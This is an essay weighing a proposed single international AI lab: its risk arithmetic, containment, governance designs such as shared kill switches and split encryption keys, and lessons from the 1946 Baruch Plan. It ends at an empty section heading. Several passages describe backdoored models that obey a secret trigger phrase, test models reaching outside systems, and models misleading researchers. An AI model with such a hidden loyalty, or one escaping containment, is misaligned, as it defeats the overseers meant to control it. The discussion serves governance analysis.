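Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* compares the lab to a collaboration of alchemists, who can't turn lead into gold any more than one alchemist can. The comparison assumes that AI researchers are as far from success as the alchemists were, which is one of the points in dispute. Alchemists also made real discoveries, including phosphorus, while failing to make gold. But they could survive thousands of failed experiments,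 whereas Yudkowsky expects the first failure with a superintelligence to kill everyone.

### One lab or several?

Continuing frontier training doesn't require limiting it to one lab. In Gan's main model, three labs that keep to the best common pace face the same 6% risk of catastrophe as one, so the benefit comes from ending the race between labs. Ordinary safety rules reduce the risk much less. In the model, requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, partly because the labs would race harder.

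Gan gets the same risk for one lab and three because he divides a fixed amount of risk among them. If each lab added its own risk, having fewer labs would be safer. If five labs each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would cause one would be about 23%.

By the same arithmetic, several labs are more likely than one to find a solution. If any one lab has a 30% chance of discovering a reliable way to control advanced AI within ten years, the chance that at least one of five independent labs succeeds is 83%. A single lab with all their money and staff would probably do better than 30%, but perhaps not much better if everyone there followed the same mistaken idea.

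These two calculations needn't conflict, because developing safety ideas is different from training dangerous models. Many groups could work on theory, study existing models and experiment with smaller ones, while a single lab did the few training runs above the threshold. But outside researchers would have to learn enough about the lab's results to improve on them, and the lab's secrecy would make that harder.

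Secrecy would also make mistakes harder to catch. If MAGIC relied on a single flawed test for deception, nobody outside would have a comparable model on which to discover the flaw. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) notes that competitors have reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and offer safer products. A monopoly removes those reasons, and it may not end racing entirely, since teams inside the project could still compete with one another. MAGIC could restore some of this scrutiny by giving a second team its own budget, access to the models and the power to stop a run. That team would have to report to someone other than the people who wanted the run to go ahead.

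Gan finds that a more radical alternative to secrecy would also slow the labs down. If they all immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. He leaves out what foreign rivals would do with the published methods. A global treaty would reduce that problem, but publication would still help anyone breaking the ban.

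One lab has a clearer advantage in security. Suppose thieves have a 20% chance of stealing a frontier model from each of three separate labs. The chance that they steal at least one is 49%. A single lab would be safer even if its fame doubled the chance of theft to 40%.

But concentrating training in one lab also makes a failure there more serious. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an online essay, warns that a single centre is more vulnerable to catastrophic accidents and attracts attackers. Forethought expects a central project to have more money for security, but adds that a large one has more people and buildings to protect and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralising Western AI development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would give a few people so much power. Its analysis assumes that China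 would remain a rival. MAGIC is meant to include China, so it would avoid much of that rivalry if the treaty worked.

### Could the lab be sealed?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had reached other organisations' computer systems. These incidents show that a capable developer can be wrong about how well it has contained a model. MAGIC's planned air gap would be a stronger barrier than a software restriction, because a model can't use a connection that doesn't exist, so the incidents aren't evidence that a properly sealed lab would fail. But MAGIC's staff would have to get containment right for years.

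Even without a network connection, the lab would not be completely sealed. Engineers would bring in data and replacement parts, and researchers would read the models' output and act on some of it, so a model could still mislead them. The lab could reduce this risk by letting few people work with its most capable systems, but then fewer people would be able to notice the lab's mistakes.

Useful results would also have to leave the lab. If the lab designed a new drug, doctors outside could test it in the usual trials before anyone relied on it. A large computer program would be harder to check, particularly if nobody outside understood how it worked. If member states eventually used a general-purpose system in their economies, as planned, the air gap would no longer protect them, and they would have to rely on the lab's judgement that the system was safe.

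## Who would control the only lab allowed to build AGI?

If the permitted lab builds an AGI that reliably does what its operators ask, the rest of the world then has to worry about the operators. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, warned in a statement to the US Senate that AI could be dangerous even if people knew how to control it, because some people would use it to seek economic, political or military dominance.

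A monopoly would make abuse of the lab more dangerous, because nobody outside would have a comparable system with which to resist. Staff or directors might take control of the lab, or the host country might seize the site. A group of member states might use the lab against everyone else. Even without a takeover, the lab might widen its ban to get rid of competitors. How easy these abuses would be depends on who votes, who holds the models and who can turn the machines off.

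### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a constitution detailed enough to test. Its model is Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The project would first aim to build AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can, and then superintelligence.

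The author has in mind a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, and compares it with three alternatives.

| Alternative | Where an international project might do better | Where it might do worse |
|---|---|---|
| A government project run by the United States alone | Less power for any one country, so less risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship; more legitimacy; formal sharing of benefits; perhaps a longer lead over competitors | More bureaucracy, which could cause delays or dangerous mistakes; more participants, so secrets are harder to keep |
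| Private companies under regulation | A monopoly is more likely, which would reduce racing and leave more time for safety; perhaps better security | More concentrated power, which someone could abuse; less innovation |
| A global project led by the United Nations | Easier to set up; fewer concessions to authoritarian governments; less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimacy; less chance of including China, which could lead to racing or conflict |

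In the middle row, the monopoly is both the main advantage and the main danger. The author tentatively prefers the international project to all three alternatives, but is least sure that it is better than well-regulated companies.

Nine countries would found the project. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join. Taiwan, China, other countries and large companies could buy shares later.

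The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, but the author accepts that because the project would gain a lead long enough to pause at dangerous moments. Under the MAGIC proposal, researchers would instead start with existing models and expand them slowly.

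Forethought divides the shares as follows:

- The United States gets 52%.
- The eight other founders get 15% between them.
- Countries "in good standing" get 10%, half of it in equal portions and half by population.
- Later members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Votes are proportional to shares, but companies have no vote. A simple majority settles most questions. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting what values it may have, deploying a model, releasing its weights, and amending or enforcing the treaty.

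Member countries would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP, which is a thousand times MAGIC's cap and about 50 times the compute used for GPT-4. They would also have to accept oversight to check that the new model could not do much to automate AI research. The monopoly would therefore cover AI that can improve AI, and many large models would remain legal outside the project.

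Countries that stayed out but obeyed the same limit and did not attack members would be in good standing. They would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. If 190 countries were in good standing and the project made a $1 trillion profit, each would get about $263 million from the portion split equally, and a country with 1% of their combined population would get another $500 million from the portion split by population. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

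The author expects many of the details to be wrong and does not plan to pursue the research further. The author also concedes that the list of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, though it may be the only feasible way to get any international control. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author reports becoming more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment. If they do, a monopoly is a lot to accept in exchange for extra time.

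### Staff and directors

A director who wanted to take over the lab could have its models trained with a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally until a crisis and then obey a small group. In its 2024 analysis of a single Western project, Forethought argues that a monopoly would make a secret loyalty easier to hide, because fewer independent experts could expose it. A monopoly also has no competitor forcing it to sell its best systems, so insiders could keep those for themselves.

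The Intelsat plan's first safeguard is a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single person or country. Settling the wording would take two-thirds of the votes. But the rule governs a written document, and the hired company does the training. An engineer could train the model to follow any order that begins with a certain phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase could question the model for months and find nothing wrong. They would need to inspect the training data and the code as well as the finished model.

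MAGIC's plan to keep staff in separate compartments would make a conspiracy harder to organise, because the conspirators would need people in several compartments. But an honest engineer who saw only one part of the training might not recognise what it was for.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, would rely on transparency. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he calls for AI developers to publish almost everything about how they train their models. Outsiders could then judge whether a bias in a model was deliberate. He compares this disclosure to the list of ingredients on food. He concedes that transparency alone would not stop a president determined to become a dictator.

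A permitted lab could not easily publish everything, because its methods would help anyone trying to break the ban. As a fallback, Kokotajlo proposes several independent auditors who can check the answers they get. He considers this much better than nothing but worries that a company or government could corrupt the auditors, or that they would miss something they could not discuss with other experts. Auditors who answered to different member states would at least be harder to corrupt all at once.

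### The host state

Any country that hosted the lab would have soldiers nearby and would control its electricity supply. Singapore, the site suggested for MAGIC, has less reason than a superpower to use the lab for domination, but it would also be less able to protect the lab from a superpower.

The Intelsat plan would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The United States would host that much mainly because its government would then be more likely to accept the plan. Two safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking everything once AGI exists. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each founder would hold a piece of the encrypted model weights. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

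Forethought suggests dividing up the weights with Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard method in cryptography. In practice, the founders would divide the key that unlocks the weights. The key is a number encoded in a polynomial, for example as the value of its curve at zero, and each founder receives a different point elsewhere on the curve. Six points determine a polynomial of degree five, so any six founders can recover the key. Five founders learn nothing about the key, because every possible key is consistent with their five points.

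This arrangement protects stored weights well. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a host that controlled the building might copy them while they were in use. Specialised chips could make that harder. Any four founders could also lock the project out of its own model by refusing to take part.

The kill switches would not help much once someone had copied the model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a proposal for a rival alliance of middle powers, reports that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. If the other founders destroyed every chip in the project, the United States could still run a stolen model on chips its companies owned.

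Forethought also doubts that the American government would tolerate foreign kill switches. A milder option would be for each founder to own some of the project's chips and be able to destroy only those. If ownership followed the founders' shares, the eight other countries would own about 22% of the chips, so destroying them would signal protest but leave the project with most of its chips.

With 52% of the votes, the American government could settle every ordinary question alone, so it might not need to seize control of the lab. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this as a deliberate choice to limit other countries' influence to a few decisions, so that the United States would agree to join and the project could act quickly.

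The United States could have more power over major decisions than that figure suggests. If companies bought the entire 23% on offer, and the count excluded their shares because they carry no votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought those shares.

In that case, only the second condition, which requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, would stop the United States from changing the AI's values or amending the treaty by itself. The plan's summary includes this condition, but its draft treaty leaves it out, perhaps by mistake. The draft should also specify how to count shares that carry no votes.

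Even if every share carried a vote, the holders other than the United States would have only 48% of the votes. They could not enforce the treaty against the United States without its consent, a problem that also arose in the dispute over vetoes in the Baruch Plan.

### A bloc of members

The lab's members could keep their promises to one another and still use the lab against everyone else. Forethought considers a scenario in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI effectively becomes a world government. It concludes that a coalition of democracies should run the project under temporary rules and give outsiders large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

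Outsiders would struggle to enforce these promises. The members would decide who was in good standing and whether to enforce the treaty. A country that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade, which might not matter much in 2026 but would be close to a full embargo once most goods were made with AI. If the members used AI to spy on that country, it could complain only to the members.

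Even if China bought all 23% of the shares on offer and received its portion of the 10% set aside for countries in good standing, it would have about a quarter of the votes, and it would need more than a third to block a major decision. MAGIC's planners hoped that both the United States and China would be sponsors. Joint sponsorship would make it harder for either to turn the lab against the other, but they could still agree to use it against smaller countries.

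The draft treaty's rules are temporary, which is supposed to limit the damage. Members must make permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had been developed. The draft does not say what happens if members cannot agree on permanent rules, and after five years with the only AGI, they might have little reason to offer outsiders better terms. Outsiders would do better to insist that some of the lab's powers end automatically at the deadline.

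### The lab's own ban

MAGIC would set the threshold that protects its own monopoly, and the Intelsat plan has a similar flaw. Under that plan, the project could change the limit of 10^27 FLOP as methods improved or as people learned more about what AI can do. The list of major decisions doesn't include changing the limit, so the United States could lower it with its own votes unless the members treated the change as a treaty amendment.

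The project could also interpret the rule about automating AI research too broadly. A good programming assistant helps engineers build AI, so an official who wanted to protect the project's sales could call a competitor's assistant dangerous. The official might even believe it, since better programming assistants would speed up AI research and it would be difficult to decide how much of a speedup to allow.

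Members could require a two-thirds vote to lower the limit. That would stop the United States from acting alone, at least if enough other countries' shares counted toward the vote. But every voting country would also be a shareholder, which creates a conflict of interest. As with MAGIC, a separate agency could avoid that conflict.

Forethought suggests another option, in which a central project would do only the initial training and safety testing. It would then have to share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Customers would have a choice of suppliers, and the lab would have no products of its own to protect. But all the companies would depend on the lab for new models, and it could favour one of them or delay deliveries to a critic. Forethought points out that competition forces companies to share and sell their technology,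 whereas a monopoly does so only by policy, which it can reverse.

The ban could also be narrower from the start. A research note in Forethought's series argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. Its author is unsure whether developers can separate these abilities. If they can't, a narrow ban would either fail to stop the dangerous systems or gradually become a broad one.

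### Several labs instead of one

These safeguards share a weakness, which is that people inside the monopoly would have to apply them. Separate labs could restrain one another without anyone's permission. This is the main reason Forethought tentatively opposed a single Western project.

The paper's argument concerns a project tied closely to the American government. A president has limited time to oversee several companies, so they would keep some independence, whereas a single project would get closer attention and more government resources. With fewer independent centres of power, a small group would have a better chance of staging a coup and making its rule permanent. People elsewhere would also have worse access to AI, because nobody would be competing to sell it to them.

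Forethought argues that a monopoly is not inevitable. High training costs will push some companies out of the market, but more than one could remain. If training an AGI cost $1 trillion and the market brought in $2.5 trillion, two companies that each trained one and split the market evenly would each make a profit of $250 billion. A government worried about one company's lead could require that company to sell the weights of older models, trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one.

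The same analysis lists ways it could be wrong. Governments might be able to protect one project from spies but not several. Regulation might fail to slow the race between Western companies, or someone might invent better checks on a central project. It also puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%. A reader who puts it at 50% could accept the analysis's whole account of coups and still prefer one lab.

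The January 2026 note favours an international project with a monopoly, but one in which several governments would watch one another, and its author still had doubts about whether this was better than well-regulated companies. The two analyses agree that a monopoly under one government is dangerous, but differ on how far other governments could restrain it.

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) proposed a network of labs in many democracies to build safe AI that could defend people against rogue AI, meaning systems that pursue harmful goals. He warned that if governments allowed only a few labs to work on the most dangerous AI, the people running them might gain too much power.

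His labs would be non-profit organisations, funded mostly by governments but independent of them. Their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards and coordinate the labs, and perhaps pool some of their computers and money. It would also work with a body representing all countries, possibly through the United Nations. The labs would keep their defensive methods secret from the public but share their progress with one another.

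Bengio argues that if a democracy with the only advanced AI collapsed, everyone would be at risk. In his network of labs, other countries would have systems of similar strength, which would protect them both in that case and if one lab accidentally released a rogue AI. Different labs could also try different lines of research.

A network of labs is a good safeguard against seizure by one host or one director, but it has drawbacks. Theft would be easier than from a single lab, and a mistake in a shared safety method could affect the whole network. The balance of power between the labs would also fail if AI made attack much easier than defence. The other labs might be unable to undo the release of a new virus, for example. Because the labs would belong to a group of democracies, the network would do less to protect countries outside it.

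A network of this kind could operate under a compute cap if the treaty licensed all of its labs. Hausenloy and colleagues' fallback of fewer than ten coordinated labs comes close. To restrain one another as Bengio wants, though, those labs would need separate directors, separate computers and their own copies of the models. If MAGIC's headquarters could dismiss every director, the network would effectively be a single lab.

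### Letting member states switch it off

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would keep development centralised but give member states the means to stop it by force. It builds on MAGIC and on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence in which countries keep one another from using AI to seize dominance by threatening to sabotage any project with that aim.

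Under the 2026 strategy, an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's frontier chips at one or a few monitored sites. AI research above a compute threshold could take place only at these sites, and the threshold would fall as methods improved. The organisation could use its own advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safe and strengthening defences. The organisation is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, which had a strong executive that governments could constrain and a parliament could dismiss.

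If a member broke the rules, the organisation could cut off its access to the best models and eventually to computing power. Members could act against the organisation, or against one another, in two ways:

- **Together.** A large enough minority could switch off the chips remotely. The strategy suggests about 30% of members, but allows that the figure might need to be above 50%.
- **Alone.** As a last resort, a country with suitable weapons could destroy a data centre. The sites would be far from cities so that an attack would kill few people.

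The collective switch is a serious restraint. With a 30% threshold, six members of a 20-member organisation could turn off the chips, so anyone who wanted to abuse the lab would need the support or inaction of 15. With a 50% threshold, ten members would have to act, and an abuser would need only 11. A lower threshold makes the lab harder to capture but easier to blackmail, because as few as six members could threaten to shut it down unless they got a larger share of its income.

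False alarms are less of a problem for the collective switch than for the missiles. Suppose each of the 20 members has a 5% chance in a given year of wrongly wanting a shutdown, and that they make mistakes independently. The chance that six or more do so in the same year is about one in 3,000. Now suppose ten members could each attack alone, each with only a 1% chance a year of doing so by mistake. Over ten years, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 63%. In reality, one false intelligence report could alarm many members at once, so the collective switch would be less reliable than in this calculation.

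A shutdown would also do more economic damage as countries came to rely on the lab's AI. Kokotajlo's own plan for the United States and China would give each country kill switches in the other's new data centres. He told 80,000 Hours that the economic damage from using them would be significant at first and would grow over time. He wants the damage to be large enough that nobody uses the switches lightly. But if hospitals and power grids depended on the lab, its directors could reasonably expect members to tolerate a good deal of abuse before turning it off.

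The threat of attack could itself cause a crisis. A host that expected a strike might first copy the models to hidden chips, and other members might attack early to prevent this. To reduce the danger, Kokotajlo proposes placing new data centres in third countries, for instance American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a government could destroy its rival's chips without bombing the rival's territory. He admits that even this could lead to a world war.

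The 2026 strategy relies on a gradual series of warnings and lesser measures to keep a strike from escalating. It would also use such warnings to press reluctant countries to join. Its author is unsure whether the whole approach would do more good than harm.

The collective switch would probably make the lab safer, provided it worked faster than insiders could copy the models. Letting members attack alone is harder to justify. It helps mainly if someone has captured the organisation and disabled the switch. Otherwise, it gives every militarily powerful member a way to start a war by mistake. Countries with missiles could attack whatever the treaty said, but the treaty need not deliberately put the chips where they are easier to attack.

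### Would private racing concentrate power more?

Supporters of a single lab can reply that competition may also end in a monopoly, with no treaty to restrain it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a secret race could leave a few companies in command of vast numbers of superintelligent AIs. Those companies might be able to destroy their competitors, and would have a reason to do it before the others caught up. The people at the top could also put their own values into the AI without anyone noticing. Scher and colleagues concede that their own proposed treaty, which has no joint lab, would create some openings for authoritarian rule, but they consider the risk smaller than on the present course.

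This is a stronger argument against racing than for a single lab. Kokotajlo opposes any AI monopoly. He wants the United States and China to slow development down and make it public, so that companies in several countries reach similar levels. Scher and colleagues would stop all developers. Brundage favours a merged project, but would let it grow gradually and bring in more countries, leaving time to correct a bad constitution.

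The comparison depends partly on how fast AI improves. At today's pace, several companies would probably survive and limit one another's power. But if AI made everyone's research ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at today's pace. A monopoly may then be unavoidable, and the remaining choice would be whether governments design it.

Forethought notes that a good central project and good regulation of several projects would both require a competent American government. A government too weak to stop five companies from cutting corners might also fail to keep an international lab within its charter. If it could manage only one of these tasks, it might find the lab easier to watch, because the lab would be a single organisation with a known site.

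Governments that left development to several companies could still merge them later, as long as none had become too powerful to control. A monopoly would be harder to undo. After ten years of one, governments that wanted competition would have to create new labs from the old lab's staff and models, and its directors would have strong reasons to resist.

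## Could governments agree on the arrangement and enforce it?

Governments have negotiated over a similar arrangement once before. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous atomic work and that no country do such work independently. The proposal failed within a year. Negotiators discussing MAGIC would have to settle the same disputes over who moves first, who inspects whom and who can block a penalty. They would also face new problems, because private companies build AI and its methods keep improving.

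### The Baruch Plan

The design came from advisers to the State Department led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as their leading physicist. They doubted that inspectors alone could stop a country from using atomic energy for military purposes. As Zaidi and Dafoe explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the advisers wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own the mines, refineries and plants that produced fissionable material, and to research weapons as well as peaceful uses. Countries could still run power stations with fuel from the authority.

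President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch left mining and refining to private industry and added penalties for violators. His speech, given in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed that only the authority be allowed to research atomic explosives. He gave two reasons, which would also apply to MAGIC. First, the authority had to be the best-informed organisation in the field to tell dangerous work from harmless work and update that distinction as science advanced. Second, a monopoly would make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant that the authority did not run would be an unmistakable warning.

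Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once an adequate system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they would consider how to make sure that everyone complied only after that.

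Each plan's order of steps favoured the country that proposed it. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States, the only country with bombs, to destroy them before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the United States would have learned Soviet secrets at that stage while giving up little, and could then have withdrawn. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its ore supplies, and the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

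A similar problem would arise with AI. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so an immediate cap on training would hurt American companies the most. A register of chips might hurt China more, because it would show how many chips the country had obtained despite American export controls, and where they were. If one of these steps had to come first, the country it hurt more would object.

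Inspection caused a second dispute, because an inspection thorough enough to reassure one government exposes the other to spying. The Americans were right to worry about a secret Soviet project, since Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows that the Soviet position on inspection shifted. In October 1946 the scientific adviser Dmitrii Skobeltsyn warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but it placed them within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

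An inspector looking for a forbidden training run might also see a company's model weights or a government's military work. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information as one drawback of their own draft treaty. They would support separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, because neither country is likely to trust the other or to rely entirely on a shared agency.

Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment. Some delegates privately called this "unrealistic", according to Time's *international faces to the sun*. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto mattered much less than the negotiators believed. If a great power broke the treaty, the only sanction likely to matter was the threat of war, and other countries could make that threat without a vote. MAGIC would have the same weakness. Its members could vote to stop selling chips to a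 small country, but that power would not let them force the United States or China to close a secret project.

On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reprints a newspaper report from that day, in which Gromyko was expected to oppose the plan in the Security Council. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

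Better terms probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. American support was also weak. Many officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and the technology to use poor ore quickly. A government that expects to stay ahead has little reason to share its lead. The United States has less reason for such confidence in AI, if Scher and colleagues are right that its lead is about six months.

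People who study the failed plan to centralize nuclear weapons draw different lessons from it. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded because the superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of weapons. If an AI treaty has to wait for similar conditions, someone may build the systems the cap is meant to prevent before the treaty is agreed.

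*Cold War to Code War*, from Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and adds that in arms control the loss of sovereignty is largely symbolic. That claim is hard to accept for frontier AI, because a government would be giving up the right to develop a technology that its companies already sell.

One failed negotiation is weak evidence about the next, and Zaidi and Dafoe list many ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. Agreement on AI is harder because its methods are widely known and its military value has no obvious limit, whereas extra bombs add little once a country can be sure of retaliating. But they also thought, in 2021, that today's great powers understood one another better than the Americans and Soviets had, and that their interests were less opposed.

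### The ban or the lab first

Miotti's timetable begins with a national cap, then a treaty, then the lab. This order puts whichever country goes first at a disadvantage. For instance, an American cap would restrain most of the leading developers and give their foreign competitors time to catch up.

Building the lab first would avoid that sacrifice, but the lab would initially be another competitor, and its members might lose interest in a ban once they had a frontier model of their own. If the ban came first, countries that joined for a share of the benefits would have to trust that the lab would follow. A single treaty could reduce both risks by setting dates for the ban and the lab's funding, and by starting chip inspections in all the leading countries at once.

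In the 1940s, American officials considered two ways of handling such stages. Baruch wanted the charter to specify them. An earlier State Department plan from December 1945 allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Under fixed stages, one delay can hold up the whole treaty. Overlapping stages avoid this, but they let a country claim the benefits of the next step while it is behind on the previous one.

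A critic on the forum LessWrong in 2026 considers a CERN for AI a distraction, and would start with an international agreement on "red lines", things no AI developer may do, followed by an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. The critic assumes that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. On that view, a new lab trying to catch up with the leaders, which is the kind politicians might actually fund, would do little for safety. A pause in which the leading companies merged would do much more, but the critic doubts that it will happen.

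Red lines already have prominent supporters. The critic cites China's premier, Li Qiang, who has said that AI development needs a line nobody may cross, and companies that agreed in Seoul to define which risks they would consider intolerable. At a summit in India, the heads of three leading AI companies also called for international oversight. This shows support for limits but not agreement on where to set them, and the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own.

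The critic also argues that governments usually agree on rules before they build the institution that enforces them. The European Union, for instance, passed its AI Act before it had settled every technical threshold. The nuclear example supports this argument less well, because the IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments can build the institution first if its early tasks are modest.

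This criticism applies less to MAGIC than to the European labs, because MAGIC's planners also put a ban first. The critic would support a pause with joint development if someone made a credible offer, such as bringing Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI into one project. The disagreement is mostly about what governments and companies can be persuaded to do.

### Whether rival companies would merge

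The same critic thinks merging the leading companies would be far harder than founding a new institution, because their chief executives have too much ego. Even Mistral, a French developer well behind the leaders, would probably resist.

Private ownership of the labs is a larger obstacle than ego. In 1946 the American government controlled the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge, so it could have handed them to the proposed international atomic authority. Governments do not own today's frontier labs and would have to buy them, force them to take part, or make joining more attractive than staying out.

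A ban could help governments recruit staff for MAGIC, because companies that could no longer train larger models would have less use for the people who know how to do it. Companies would be less willing to give up their chips than their staff, since they would still need the chips to run models for paying customers. Governments might therefore have to supply most of MAGIC's hardware themselves.

MAGIC could begin without any merger, by studying models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1. Its researchers would need the companies' cooperation later if they wanted to learn from unpublished methods or the strongest existing models.

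The United States restricts China's access to high-end chips, although it has licensed some sales, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. If both countries were full members of the lab, Chinese scientists would work with the kind of hardware that US policy has tried to keep from them. To accept this, the US government would have to decide that an uncontrolled race was a greater danger than helping a rival.

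### Where the lab would stand

Baruch proposed spreading the authority's dangerous plants around the world, as Acheson and Lilienthal's advisers had recommended. If the authority collapsed, each of the main countries would have some on its territory, so none would suddenly be far ahead. But any host might seize its plants, and Baruch estimated that it could then produce a bomb in 12 months.

Governments would have much less warning with AI. A country that seized a data centre containing a finished model could start using it as soon as it got past the encryption. Putting a complete copy in each member country would keep the members equal if the treaty failed, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the model from.

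Members could instead spread the chips across member countries and keep the most capable models at one site. If the treaty broke down, each country would have computing power but would need to train or steal a model before it could use that power for anything new. The host country would have a head start because it would already have the models. This is a reason to choose a small neutral host such as Singapore, as Hausenloy and colleagues suggest, though the United States and China would both have to regard it as neutral.

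### How wide membership could be

A treaty with few members looks like a cartel. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* warns that a "club" of technologically advanced countries could deepen global inequality, a complaint critics also make about the nuclear regime. Countries left out would have less reason to enforce the treaty's rules.

If every member took part in the research, adding members would increase the risk of leaks. Suppose each country's team has a 2% chance a year of passing an important secret to an outsider. With five independent teams, the chance of at least one leak a year is about 10%, and with 50 it is about 64%. For this reason, the MAGIC proposal would open the moratorium to all countries but limit the sensitive research to a few.

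Baruch also proposed to limit the risk by disclosing secrets in stages. The United States would first tell other governments enough to understand its proposal, then share more once they had ratified the treaty and created the authority. MAGIC could similarly let a country's scientists see more as inspectors gained access to its data centres. If the country later left, the others could stop sharing new results, but its scientists would keep what they had already learned.

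### Countries that stay out

According to Scher and colleagues, a cap that bound only the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up. They expect the two countries could bring in nearly everyone else by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by imposing sanctions if that failed. If a country kept building towards superintelligence, members could cut off its supply of chips and eventually take further steps to disrupt the project.

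MAGIC would add a share in the lab's benefits to these inducements. This would work only if countries couldn't get the same benefits without joining. Suppose the lab discovered a cheap drug for malaria. If it withheld the drug from poor countries that had not joined, people would die, and once the formula was public, chemists elsewhere could copy it. Access to a general-purpose model would be a better inducement because the lab could revoke it. But the lab could offer such a model only after learning how to make it safe, which might take decades.

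Some countries might doubt that the larger powers would keep their promises. A reader commenting on *you need to know about the baruch plan* points out that Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances, and that Russia later invaded it. The reader acknowledges that Ukraine could not simply have used those weapons. But a government that gave up frontier AI for a seat at MAGIC would still want a stronger guarantee than an assurance, perhaps some of the lab's chips on its own territory.

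Countries outside the treaty could weaken it even if they never trained a large model. They could recruit people who had left the lab, or rent data centres to companies that wanted to avoid the cap. Export controls would make this harder as long as nearly all advanced chips came from a few suppliers in treaty countries.

Members can also leave. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. A country that left MAGIC would lose its share of the income, but it might have learned enough as a member to make leaving worthwhile.

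### How the lab would help and hurt enforcement

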